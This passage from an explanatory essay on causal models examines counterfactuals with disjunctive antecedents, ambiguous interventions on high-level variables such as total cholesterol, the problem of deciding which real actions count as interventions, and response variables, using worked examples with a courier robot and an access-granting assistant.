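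The structural analyst answers that the probability of good food is defined, but as an interval. It lies between the probabilities at restaurant 3 and restaurant 2, which are 0.2 and 0.8 in the example above. To get a single number, the model has to include how each driver responds to a shorter list of options. Assuming that the population preserves its ratios is "utterly ad hoc".

The structural analyst is right that we need this extra information, but that need also supports the opposing view. A model with an equation for how a driver chooses from any list of restaurants gives a definite answer, so the original model was incomplete for this question. We could find out drivers' second choices by asking for "anywhere but restaurant 1" on enough evenings. When a person or mechanism would select how the antecedent comes true, the weights are facts about that person or mechanism, so it is false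 that nothing principled can fix them.

Pearl also shows that imaging on an "or" always amounts to assuming that the agent follows a random policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. The agent first observes everything that its action can't affect, then chooses at random among the options, in proportion to how often each used to occur in those circumstances. Any other way of weighting the options amounts to assuming a different random policy.

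Setting w to 0.75 means that the courier robot takes the tunnel three times out of four when it can't use the bridge. If its software actually sends it to the ferry whenever the bridge is unavailable, w is zero and the answer of 0.375 is wrong. Supporters of imaging can accept this. Joyce, whose imaging formula Pearl uses, pointed out to Pearl that they needn't apply the formula to an "or" unless they have enough information to determine which worlds are closest, and that this would take a great deal.

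### Averaging over realisations

Lassiter argues that the limits on antecedents may be harmless for some modelling purposes, but not for a theory of what sentences mean. In 2012 the philosopher R. A. Briggs extended causal models to antecedents containing "or" and "not". Under Briggs's rule, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds under every intervention that would make the antecedent true.

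*Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) illustrates the rule with a firing squad. A captain signals, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have been fatal. Under the rule, it is false that the prisoner would have survived if one of the soldiers had not fired. We could make the antecedent true by stopping the first soldier, the second, or both, and the prisoner survives only if we stop both. It is also false that the prisoner would still have died, because the prisoner survives if neither soldier fires.

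Briggs's rule needs no weights because it does not choose among realisations. If the tunnel lane was open this morning, it is true that the courier would have been on time if it had not taken the bridge. If the lane was closed, it is neither true that the courier would have been on time nor true that it would have been late. Each case has a probability of 0.5, so the probability that the courier would have been late is between 0 and 0.5, the same interval as before.

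Rosella and Sprenger want a single probability, so they take a weighted average over the ways the antecedent can come true. In their version of the story, soldiers sometimes disobey and shots sometimes fail to kill. We know that the prisoner died, but not who fired. The probability that the prisoner would have survived is 0.598 if we stop either soldier alone, and 0.9 if we stop both.

The weights depend on how much each intervention changes the model. Rosella and Sprenger count the pairs of variables in which the first affects the second:

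1. The original model has five such pairs. The captain affects both soldiers and the prisoner, and each soldier affects the prisoner.
2. Stopping one soldier leaves four, because the captain no longer affects that soldier.
3. Stopping both leaves two, because the captain no longer affects anything.

The three interventions therefore remove one, one and three pairs. Rosella and Sprenger make the weights inversely proportional to these numbers, which gives 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The probability of survival is then 6/7 × 0.598 + 1/7 × 0.9, or about 0.64. A plain average would give about 0.70, but they see no compelling reason to use one.

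They argue that this is better than imaging because the answer always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities for the separate realisations. Imaging gives 0.56 or 0.57, depending on which worlds count as closest, and both are below the 0.598 for stopping one soldier. Rosella and Sprenger call this paradoxical, but it happens because supposing that at least one soldier did not fire often requires a smaller change than supposing that a particular one did not, so the prisoner survives less often. For example, if only the first soldier fired, imagining that the first soldier did not fire means that nobody did, whereas it is already true that at least one of the two did not fire, so imaging on that changes nothing.

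The weights are harder to defend. Taking the tunnel and taking the ferry each remove the arrow from the courier's setting to its route. Counting arrows therefore gives the two routes equal weight, and the probability of a late arrival is 0.25, even if the ferry runs only once a month.

The weights also change with the amount of detail in the model. Suppose we add a variable for the first soldier's bullet. Stopping that soldier now removes two pairs, because the captain no longer affects the bullet either, and stopping both removes four. The weights become 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, although nothing about the soldiers has changed. If one soldier were a better shot than the other, the new weights would change the answer.

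### The two-switches experiment

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested how people understand antecedents like these. They described a hallway with a light and a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. At the moment both are up, so the light is on. The experiment used five sentences:

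1. If switch A was down, the light would be off.
2. If switch B was down, the light would be off.
3. If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off.
4. If the two switches were not both up, the light would be off.
5. If the two switches were not both up, the light would be on.

The antecedents of sentences 3 and 4 are true in exactly the same worlds. If nothing else about an antecedent matters, the two sentences must have the same truth value.

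Closest-worlds theories also predict that anyone who accepts sentences 1 and 2 should accept sentence 4, however we measure closeness. In any closest world where the switches aren't both up, at least one is down. If A is down, that world must also be one of the closest worlds where A is down, and the same goes for B. So if the light is off in all the closest worlds where A is down and all the closest worlds where B is down, it is off in all the closest worlds where the switches aren't both up.

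Ciardelli and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and required an approval rating of at least 95%. Each participant saw a picture of the circuit with a short description and judged two sentences as true, false or indeterminate. One was a target sentence and the other was a filler with an obvious answer, included to check attention. Half the participants saw the target first.

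One preliminary test confirmed that people treat "A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" as equivalent when they stand alone. Another confirmed, on a seven-point scale, that sentences 3 and 4 sound equally natural. Three later tests checked alternative explanations of the results.

Most participants judged sentences 1, 2 and 3 true, but few judged sentence 4 true. Ciardelli and colleagues conclude that "or" presents two separate suppositions, one for each switch. In each case we hold the other switch fixed, so the light goes off. "Not both up" puts both switches in question at once, so we hold neither fixed. They could both be down, and then the light would be on.

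This is a problem for both of the rules that extend causal models. Briggs's rule includes the case where both switches are down whether the antecedent says "or" or "not both", so it makes sentence 3 false, although most people accept it. Rosella and Sprenger average over the same realisations for both antecedents, so they would have to give sentences 3 and 4 the same probability. (In the simplest model of the circuit their formula gives no probability at all. Nothing in that model causes the switches' positions, so setting a switch removes no arrows, and the weights would require dividing by zero.)

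It is less clear that the two sentences differ in meaning. If one were true and the other false, a sentence asserting the first and denying the second should sound fine, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz marks such a sentence as doubtful. A comment on Schwarz's post suggests an explanation from Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, which appeals to the question under discussion and how people interpret the negation. On either view, the wording of an antecedent affects which realisations people consider but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

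### The "or" inside total cholesterol

An antecedent can come true in several ways even if it doesn't contain "or" or "not". Total cholesterol, the earlier example of a high-level variable, is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is bad for the heart, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is good for it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) simplifies the example by letting each be either 0 or 1. A total of 1 then means that LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, or the reverse. The intervention do(total = 1) therefore means setting LDL and HDL to one of these combinations or the other, although it is written in the same form as do(route = tunnel).

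*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes this problem in trials that assigned patients to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some trials found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. The diets could change the total through either LDL or HDL.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a numerical version. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with a mean of zero and the same spread, and the mean level of heart disease is 2·LDL − HDL. (The scales are artificial, so values can be negative.) Raising total cholesterol by 1 raises heart disease by 2 if only LDL changes, but lowers it by 1 if only HDL changes.

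Suppose a researcher records only total cholesterol and heart disease. Among people with a total of t, LDL and HDL each average t/2 because they vary in the same way, so mean heart disease in this group is 2 × t/2 − t/2 = t/2. A model fitted to these records predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise heart disease by 0.5, which isn't the effect of changing either lipoprotein alone.

The prediction is correct for a treatment that splits the increase equally between LDL and HDL. In general, if a share s of the increase comes from LDL and the rest from HDL, heart disease changes by 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1. The fitted model in effect sets s to one half, though nobody chose that value. The change can also fall outside the range from −1 to 2. For example, a treatment that raised LDL by 2 and lowered HDL by 1 would raise heart disease by 5.

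In 2004 the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol to illustrate what they called *ambiguous manipulations*, which change a high-level variable without specifying how its components change. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) explains why we can't model such a change by replacing the total's causal equation. The total has no such equation, because it is the sum of its components by definition. If we set it to a new value and leave the components' equations alone, the model becomes inconsistent. We have to disconnect at least one component from its usual causes, and setting the total doesn't determine which.

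This kind of ambiguity is common. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that surgeons can perform a cataract operation at different times and places and with slightly different equipment. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) discuss body mass index, which people could lower by dieting, having gastric surgery or losing a limb. They report that Spirtes and Scheines think composite variables have no clear meaning under intervention, and that Pearl seems to hold a similar view.

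Johnston and colleagues find this too strict. Someone who starts a new diet will also walk down different supermarket aisles and fill the kitchen with different smells, but we don't have to show that each of these changes is irrelevant before concluding that an overweight person who loses weight on the diet will probably have a healthier heart. But they accept that reasonable ways of losing weight could have different effects, and say they don't know how to resolve the problem in this form.

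### When the realisation makes no difference

Rubenstein and colleagues give a condition under which we can safely ignore the realisations. It compares a detailed model with a summary model and uses two rules:

- τ converts each detailed state into a summary state. In the cholesterol example, it adds LDL and HDL and leaves heart disease as it is.
- ω converts each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the summary model.

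The summary model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))),

where X stands for the detailed variables and Y for the summary variables. In other words, we get the same probabilities if we intervene on the details and then summarise the result as we do if we intervene directly on the summary.

Every intervention on the summary must also correspond to at least one permitted intervention on the details, so that someone could carry it out. And if we can perform one detailed intervention on top of another, the same must hold for their summaries. For example, suppose one number is 1 and we set a second to 0, which makes their sum 1. We can then set the first number to 0 as well, without undoing anything. But a summary model that treats these two steps as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0" fails the second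 requirement, because those interventions contradict each other.

If two detailed interventions count as the same summary intervention, the equation requires both to produce the same probabilities for the summary variables. It then doesn't matter which one we use, so we don't need weights. Total cholesterol fails this test because raising LDL by 1 and raising HDL by 1 both raise the total by 1 but affect the heart differently.

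Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages can pass the test. In a linear model where one group of variables affects another, we can replace each group with its average if every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second and we only intervene on a whole group at once. LDL has an effect of 2 and HDL an effect of −1, so they don't meet the first condition.

Whether a summary passes depends on which outcome we care about and which interventions we permit. As *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out, total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depends only on the total. If we allow only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally, it passes even for heart disease. Body mass index is more likely to pass if we exclude amputation. Such exclusions are often reasonable, but someone has to choose them and must already trust the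 detailed model.

An exact transformation guarantees that the two models agree about the effects of interventions. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to counterfactuals, which Rubenstein and colleagues say they haven't considered. Suppose the tunnel has two lanes and a road crew tosses a coin each night to decide which one to close. In heavy traffic, a courier in the closed lane is late and a courier in the open lane is not. Both lanes have the same forecast, so a model that doesn't distinguish them still predicts arrivals correctly. But if we learn that the left lane was closed this morning, we can infer that the courier would have been late in that lane and on time in the other. To say what would have happened if the courier had taken the tunnel, we again have to decide how to weight the lanes.

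### The distribution that has to be added

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) considers how to define high-level counterfactuals using a detailed model when several detailed states correspond to one high-level value. This would require two additional kinds of probability distribution. The first gives the probability of each detailed state when the high-level variable has a certain value. The second gives the probability of each detailed intervention when someone intervenes to set the high-level variable to that value. Beckers notes that the second requires a theory of interventions containing "or", because setting the high-level variable means setting the details to one of the corresponding states or another. Pearl's taxi driver example raises the same problem, but it is considerably more complicated with two models, and Beckers leaves it for future work.

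The two distributions are easy to confuse. We can estimate the first by measuring LDL and HDL in people with a given total. The second depends on how someone would change the total, which we can't learn from those measurements. The model that predicts an increase of 0.5 uses the first distribution in place of the second. We make the same substitution if we preserve the overall ratio between restaurants 2 and 3, because we then assume that drivers will choose between the two in the same proportions when they can't go to restaurant 1.

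We can list the realisations of total cholesterol and find out which of them a particular diet produces. Beckers doubts that we can do this for many everyday concepts that play a causal role, such as inflation, civil war, being grateful and acting like an idiot. Nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as someone being grateful, and Beckers thinks this reflects how we use the word as well as our ignorance. So when we ask what would have happened if someone had been grateful, we have no definite set of realisations to assign weights to.

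## Which real actions count as interventions

"Do" can refer to an operation on a model or to an act in the world. The difference matters whenever we test a model, because we have to decide which intervention an act corresponds to before we can compare its result with a prediction. Pearl's definition of an intervention doesn't settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that the definition leaves open whether anything could actually change the variable in the way the new equation requires. This is an obvious problem for a concept like gratitude, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that it is also a problem for two quantities that anyone can measure.

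### Three attempts to set B to 5

Their example is a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average zero and follow bell curves, A with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and B with a variance of 2, and they tend to rise together. Omar is sure that no hidden factor affects both, but doesn't know which causes which. The measurements fit two models equally well:

- A causes B, and B equals A plus random noise with variance 1.
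- B causes A, and A equals half of B plus random noise with variance 1/2.

Sofia is sure that A causes B, and tells Omar to test this by setting B to 5. If she is right, A will still have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If B causes A, the average of A will change to 2.5.

Omar makes three attempts. After the first, A averages 2 and B averages 0, both vary more than before, and they still rise together. Sofia objects that B isn't 5, so Omar hasn't done what she asked. After the second, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Omar wonders whether this refutes her, and Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. After the third, B is always 5 and A behaves as it did originally. Sofia says this is what she predicted.

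Sofia accepts an attempt only if B is always 5 and the distribution of A hasn't changed. But she predicted exactly those results, so every attempt she accepts must confirm her prediction. Omar could have produced the same result even if B caused A, by setting B to 5 and then forcing A back to its old distribution.

### Interpretations and validity

To make the missing step explicit, Jørgensen and colleagues start with a set of actions that someone could take, including doing nothing. Each action gives the measured variables some probability distribution. The model is a separate object, consisting of a graph of direct causes and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. (This kind of model is simpler to work with than a structural causal model, but they think their argument applies equally to both.)

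An *interpretation of actions* is a rule saying which of the model's interventions each action counts as. An action can count as one intervention, several or none, and doing nothing always counts as none. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if, whenever action a counts as intervention d,

P_a(Z) = P(Z | do(d)).

Z stands for the measured variables, and P_a for their actual probabilities after the action. The model's predictions therefore have to be right for every action that counts as an intervention, and the result of any other action can't refute the model.

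### Why the natural reading is circular

The most obvious interpretation copies the definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it meets three conditions:

1. Those variables now behave as the intervention specifies. For do(B = 5), this means that B is always 5.
2. Every other variable depends on its direct causes exactly as the model says it did before.
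3. The action creates no dependencies between variables that the graph rules out.

These conditions guarantee that the model's prediction is correct. By condition 3, we can write the probabilities after the action as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. By condition 1, the factors for the intervened variables are the ones the intervention specifies. By condition 2, the other factors are the same as in the original model. The model's prediction for the intervention is the product of these same factors, so it must match the probabilities after the action.

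The argument does not depend on the model having the right causes. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the original observations is interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute it.

For example, Omar's third attempt seems to refute the reversed model, in which B causes A. That model predicted that A would average 2.5, but A averaged 0. A defender of the reversed model can argue as Sofia did. In that model, if A averages 0 when B is 5, then A no longer depends on B as it used to, so by condition 2 Omar must have intervened on A as well as on B. The reversed model's prediction is exactly right for the intervention that sets B to 5 and gives A its old distribution.

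Under the circular interpretation, a causal model can never wrongly predict the result of a randomised experiment, so no such experiment can rule it out. This conflicts with what researchers often assume, which is that experiments can rule out causal models even when observations can't. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a standard textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, which counts a model as false if it fits the observations but wrongly predicts the result of a randomised experiment. The circular interpretation also makes the model useless for planning, because we can't tell which intervention an action corresponds to until we have seen its result.

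### Four reasonable requirements

Perhaps a better rule would avoid the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four requirements that we might want a rule to meet:

- *Matching (D1)*: if the result of an action is exactly what the model predicts for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- *Single identity (D2)*: an action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
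- *Independence (D3)*: whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- *No new dependencies (D4)*: an action that creates a dependency the graph rules out counts as no intervention at all.

Any rule that meets all four requirements provably agrees with the circular rule about every action that changes the distribution of the measured variables. Suppose a rule meets the requirements and action a counts as intervention d.

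1. Since a counts as an intervention, it creates no new dependencies. We can therefore describe its result by giving each variable's distribution given its direct causes. Let e be the intervention that replaces all the model's original distributions with these. The model's prediction for e is then exactly the result of a.
2. By matching, a counts as e when e is among the interventions we are considering.
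3. By independence, adding e to the interventions under consideration doesn't stop a from counting as d.
4. By single identity, the model must make the same prediction for d as for e. So the result of a is what the model predicts for d.

An action therefore counts as a given intervention only if the model's prediction for that intervention comes true. Matching adds the converse, which gives the circular rule that an action counts as the intervention if and only if the prediction comes true.

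Suppose Omar insists that his second attempt, which left A at 1 and B at 5, was a case of do(B = 5) and refutes Sofia's model. Sofia can reply that her model also allows the joint intervention do(A = 1, B = 5) and predicts the result Omar saw. Matching then implies that he performed the joint intervention, and single identity implies that he didn't also perform do(B = 5), since her model predicts a different result for it. Omar can't object that nobody had mentioned the joint intervention, because independence makes that irrelevant.

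Matching seems the easiest requirement to give up, because it uses an act's result to decide what the act was. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong pill and the patient happens to respond as they would have to the right one, the nurse still gave the wrong pill.

### Stricter readings

Jørgensen and colleagues look for interpretations that give up some of the requirements. One gives up matching by allowing only *perfect* interventions, which cut a variable off from its direct causes completely. Setting B to 5 is perfect, but making B respond half as strongly to A is not. Under this interpretation, a variable that we haven't intervened on must still depend on its direct causes, but the model can be wrong about how, including how strongly. If the variable has no causes in the model, its distribution must stay the same.

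Another reading drops single identity. An action counts as an intervention on B if it changes B in the specified way, whatever else it changes. Omar's second attempt then counts as do(A = 1), as do(B = 5), and as both together. This is called the single-variable reading because a model can pass every test only if each action behaves like an intervention on one variable.

Applying both readings to Omar's attempts gives these verdicts:

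| Result of the attempt | Sofia's model, perfect only | Sofia's model, single-variable | Reversed model, perfect only | Reversed model, single-variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A averages 2, B averages 0, still correlated | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| A always 1, B always 5 | passes | refuted | passes | refuted |
| A as before, B always 5 | passes | passes | passes | refuted |

The attempt that Sofia dismissed because B wasn't 5 now refutes her model. It raised the average of A from 0 to 2 while B still varied with A, so it counts as an intervention on A under both readings. If B were A plus noise, as in her model, B would also have averaged 2, but it averaged 0.

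The last row shows a weakness of allowing only perfect interventions. When B is always 5, A can't vary with B, so under the reversed model A counts as something Omar set separately. The standard experiment of fixing one variable and watching the other therefore doesn't refute that model. Omar would do better to raise the average of A by 2 and let B respond. If Sofia is right, B will also rise by 2. Under the reversed model, this counts as an intervention on B and A should rise by only 1, so the result would refute that model.

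The single-variable reading gives the expected result for the last row, but it also makes Sofia's model invalid if anyone can change A and B together, even if A does cause B. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this reading can rule out every model of a pair of variables. Under it, no model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid for interventions on both, whichever is the cause.

Dropping the other requirements helps less. If we drop only the ban on new dependencies, every model that fits the observations and has an arrow between each pair of variables is still valid. The rule they construct to violate only independence is artificial, and they don't expect it to be useful.

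### The simplest way to go left

A third alternative is to consider how complicated an action is. Suppose someone who gets little exercise wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. We could pay similar people to smoke a pack and measure their hearts before and after. But if the participants also start a strict exercise routine to make up for the cigarettes, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone.

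We can't require that smoking be the only thing that changes, because smokers have to carry lighters and take breaks, and we also want to let smoking affect their hearts. The exercisers seem to be a problem because they did more than taking up smoking requires. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore propose starting with all the actions that count as an intervention under the single-variable reading and keeping only the simplest.

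This requires a measure of simplicity, and they use a small example to show how much depends on it. Someone chooses among six positions with equal probability and receives a reward of +1 or −1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | left | left | left | right | right | right |
| Reward | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Steps from the start | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

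A researcher records only the side and the reward. Two of the three positions on the left pay +1, so the researcher's model says that going left gives a reward of +1 with probability 2/3. Whether this is correct depends on which actions count as going left:

- If every action that ends up on the left counts, the model is wrong. Someone who always goes to position 1 gets +1 every time.
- If the simplest action is the most random one, the model is right. The most random way of going left chooses positions 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and the chance of +1 is then 2/3.
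- If the simplest action takes the fewest steps, the model is wrong again. The shortest way of going left is to position 2, which always pays −1, although the model gives this a probability of only 1/3.

The positions, rewards and model are the same in all three cases. The two measures of simplicity weight the realisations of "went left" differently. Measuring by randomness gives each position on the left a weight of 1/3, while measuring by distance gives position 2 all the weight.

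There are reasonable arguments for both measures. Someone who says only "go left" hasn't asked for any particular position, which favours randomness. But a tired walker given this instruction will probably go to position 2. If we are asking about that walker, the weights depend on the walker's habits, as they depended on the drivers' habits in Pearl's taxi example.

### Similarity returns

Choosing the simplest action is much like choosing the closest possible world. In an earlier version of their paper, Jørgensen and colleagues compare their interpretations with philosophical theories of "if". Under the single-variable reading, a prediction about do(B = 5) has to hold for every action that sets B to 5, which makes it what philosophers call a *strict* conditional.

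Lewis described a problem with strict conditionals in 1973. It can be true both that a party would have been lively if Otto had come and that it would have been dreary if Otto and Anna had both come. But a strict conditional requires the party to be lively in every case where Otto comes, including those where Anna comes too.

Sofia's model similarly predicts that A will average 0 if we set B to 5, and that A will be 1 if we set A to 1 and B to 5. These predictions conflict under the single-variable reading, because every action that sets both variables also counts as setting B. They need not conflict if only the simplest actions count, since an action that sets both variables usually isn't the simplest way to set B.

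The closest-worlds theory of Lewis and Stalnaker avoids the conflict in the same way. Simplicity here has the role that closeness has in their theory, and both raise the question of how to measure them.

Galles and Pearl suggested measuring the distance between two worlds by the smallest number of local interventions needed to turn one into the other. Jørgensen and colleagues object that deriving the measure from the causal model brings back the circular interpretation, because the model under test then determines which actions are simple. The measure therefore has to come from outside the model. Pearl's claim that similarity is an afterthought may be right about calculations within a model, but under this non-circular interpretation we need something like similarity before the model can make predictions about actions.

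### Woodward's definition

The philosopher James Woodward defines interventions in terms of how a change comes about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I doesn't directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X also causes I.
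- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

The encyclopedia uses a drug that has no effect of its own to illustrate the rule that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it changes. If an experimenter gives people the drug and they recover because they expect it to work, the experimenter's action has affected their recovery by a route that bypasses the drug.

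These conditions also help decide which of the ways the courier could have come to take the tunnel count as interventions on the route. An accident that shuts the bridge and pushes its traffic into the tunnel doesn't count, because it affects the arrival time through both the traffic and the courier's route. An order from a dispatcher who has heard that the tunnel lane is open doesn't count either, because the open lane both prompts the order and speeds up the trip. Using a coin toss to change the route setting does count.

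Woodward's conditions therefore give a reason to attribute the change of route entirely to the changed setting, as Pearl's procedure does, if we want to know what difference the route made. If we want to know how the courier would most likely have come to take the tunnel, the dispatcher may well be part of the answer.

The conditions are less helpful with the six positions. If a position can affect the reward other than through the side, every way of going left violates the conditions. If it can't, a coin toss that sends the walker to position 1 and one that sends the walker to position 2 can both satisfy them, and we still have to choose between the two.

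### Is Woodward's definition circular too?

Woodward wants to use interventions to explain what it means for X to cause Y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Pearl's definition can't easily serve this purpose. It requires an intervention on X to leave intact any mechanism by which X affects Y, so the definition already refers to the relationship we want to explain. Woodward's conditions mention many causal relationships, but not the one between X and Y.

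In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, Baumgartner argues that methods based on Woodward's account can't uncover a causal structure in a finite number of steps. A regress could arise because, before we can use a coin toss to find out whether the route affects lateness, we need to know that the toss determines the route and doesn't affect lateness in any other way. These are causal claims too, so if we can establish causal claims only by intervening, we need further interventions to establish them, and so on.

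The encyclopedia defends Woodward by arguing that the circularity isn't vicious. We use what we know about some causal relationships to find out about a different one. Experiments do teach us about causes, so there must be a way to do this without already knowing the answer.

It also argues that Woodward's account isn't trivial, because it conflicts with other theories of causation. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, then on Woodward's account the failure caused the death, because watering the plant would have saved it. Theories that require a continuous physical process between cause and effect imply that the failure didn't cause the death.

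This is a good answer to the complaint that the definition is empty, but it only partly answers Baumgartner. It explains how we can add to our causal knowledge, but not how we could get all of it from interventions. We can avoid the regress if we accept some causal claims on other grounds, as we do in practice. For example, nobody runs a trial to check whether tossing a coin causes traffic jams, because everything else we know about coins makes this unlikely.

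### Grounding interventions in a more detailed model

Explaining high-level interventions using low-level ones leads to another regress. The exact transformations discussed earlier pair each intervention on a detailed model with one on a summary model. This suggests that someone intervenes to go left if they perform a detailed intervention that takes them to position 1, 2 or 3. But someone can go to position 1 at different speeds and by different paths, so we then need to know which actions count as going there. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that answering this would presumably take a still more detailed model, and that in most applications no level is free of ambiguity.

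They also show that a valid detailed model can have an invalid summary. Suppose a variable takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and we write these as 00, 01, 10 and 11, treating the two digits as separate variables that don't affect each other. This summary meets an even stricter standard than exact transformation. But setting the original variable to 1 makes both digits 0, and under the single-variable reading this counts as setting the second digit to 0. The summary predicts that the first digit will then be 0 only half the time, although it is always 0.

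Artificial neural networks are an exception to the regress. Researchers can overwrite the activation of a single neuron, which is the number it passes on to other neurons, and know exactly which intervention they have performed. Engineers built the network to carry out these calculations, so its causal structure is part of its design. Other causal models would also pass every test under the circular interpretation, but we already have a good reason to accept the one that matches the design. The same is true of the courier's route setting if it is a line in a program that an engineer can edit.

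But even with a complete description of the neurons, we wouldn't know how to intervene on a high-level property of the network. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could train it on people's ratings of its answers, or have it judge its own answers against a set of written principles. We have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of performing the same intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a theory of the model's behaviour has to specify which actions count, for example by stating how the model's other attributes may change.

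### What experiments can still show

The impossibility result limits what an experiment alone can show about a causal model. If a prediction fails, either the model is wrong or the action wasn't the intervention we took it to be. Scientists in other fields face a similar choice when a surprising measurement could be due to a faulty instrument. They check the instrument separately and don't declare it faulty just because they dislike the reading.

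We can decide which actions count as interventions before we see their results. Suppose Omar and Sofia had agreed that turning a certain dial to a certain mark counts as setting B to 5. If A had then moved to 1, contrary to Sofia's prediction, she would have had to give up her model or find independent evidence that the dial also affects A. She could still have been right about the dial, but the failed prediction alone wouldn't have shown it. Under such an agreement, we no longer match actions to interventions by their results, because turning the dial counts as do(B = 5) even if the result fits another intervention better.

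Jørgensen and colleagues think that successful science often works this way because experimental protocols, background knowledge and conventions restrict which actions count as interventions. A smoking trial, for instance, can forbid participants from starting an exercise routine. But they doubt that this shared understanding exists everywhere, and point to experiments that a language model proposes, a human carries out and the model then evaluates. The human and the model may rely on different unstated ideas about what it means to change only B.

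Causal models are still useful. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue for treating them as tools that help a limited agent decide what to do, and for preferring models that are good enough to act on over mathematical guarantees. When an agent plans with a model, the actions it can choose partly determine how to interpret the model. The courier can test "take the tunnel" by sending its usual command, without considering every other way it could end up in the tunnel.

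Interventions on the courier's beliefs are harder to interpret. To make it believe that traffic is light, an engineer could send it a false report, edit its memory or retrain it on quiet mornings. A false report might leave it trusting its other sensors, while retraining might change how it reads every later report. The courier could take different routes on the same morning depending on the method used, so a model that contains only do(belief = light) makes no definite prediction until someone specifies which method counts as the intervention.

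## Models that agree on every experiment and disagree on counterfactuals

Suppose a software assistant in an office decides whether to grant requests for access to files. Users can phrase a request in two ways, 0 and 1, and the assistant grants it half the time under either phrasing. One user chose phrasing 0, and the assistant refused. Would it have granted the request under phrasing 1?

The antecedent sets one variable to one value, and anyone can make it true by typing the other sentence. It avoids the problems with "or", high-level variables and deciding which actions count as interventions. Even so, one model of the assistant gives the answer 1 and another gives 0, and no experiment with the two phrasings can distinguish the models.

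### Response variables

On any given occasion, there are only four ways the assistant could respond to the two phrasings. Three models give these different probabilities:

| Kind of case | Under phrasing 0 | Under phrasing 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the phrasing | refuses | accepts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reverses the phrasing | accepts | refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
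| Always accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always refuses | refuses | refuses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A *response variable* is a background factor that records which row a case belongs to. It specifies how one unit (here, one request on one occasion) would respond to every possible value of its causes. As Beckers explains, Pearl uses response variables to turn any model with chancy causal relations into a deterministic one.

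The three models fit the same experiments. In every model, the rows where the assistant accepts phrasing 1 (the first and third) add up to 0.5, and so do the rows where it accepts phrasing 0 (the second and third). More trials won't distinguish the models, because each case receives only one phrasing.

The assistant refused this morning under phrasing 0, so only the first and last rows are possible. In model A, the case must be in the first row, so the assistant would certainly have accepted phrasing 1. In model B, it must be in the last row, so the assistant would certainly have refused. In model C, the two rows are equally likely, so the probability that it would have accepted is 0.5.

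Enough tunnel trips would expose a false equation for the tunnel in the courier's model, but they couldn't settle the choice between models A and B. As *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) explains in a study of generated images, matching a variable's distribution given its causes doesn't, in general, determine which values of the background factors go with which outcomes.

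### How much experiments can settle

Experiments do sometimes narrow the answer. Let a₀ and a₁ be the acceptance rates under the two phrasings, and let f be the share of cases that follow the phrasing. These cases accept phrasing 1 and refuse phrasing 0, so f can't exceed a₁ or 1 − a₀. If a₁ is greater than a₀, the difference can only come from cases that follow the phrasing, so f must be at least a₁ − a₀. To get the probability that a refused request would have succeeded under phrasing 1, we divide f by the share of refusals under phrasing 0:

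max(0, a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀) ≤ P(would have accepted 1 | refused 0) ≤ min(a₁, 1 − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

| Accepts phrasing 0 | Accepts phrasing 1 | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

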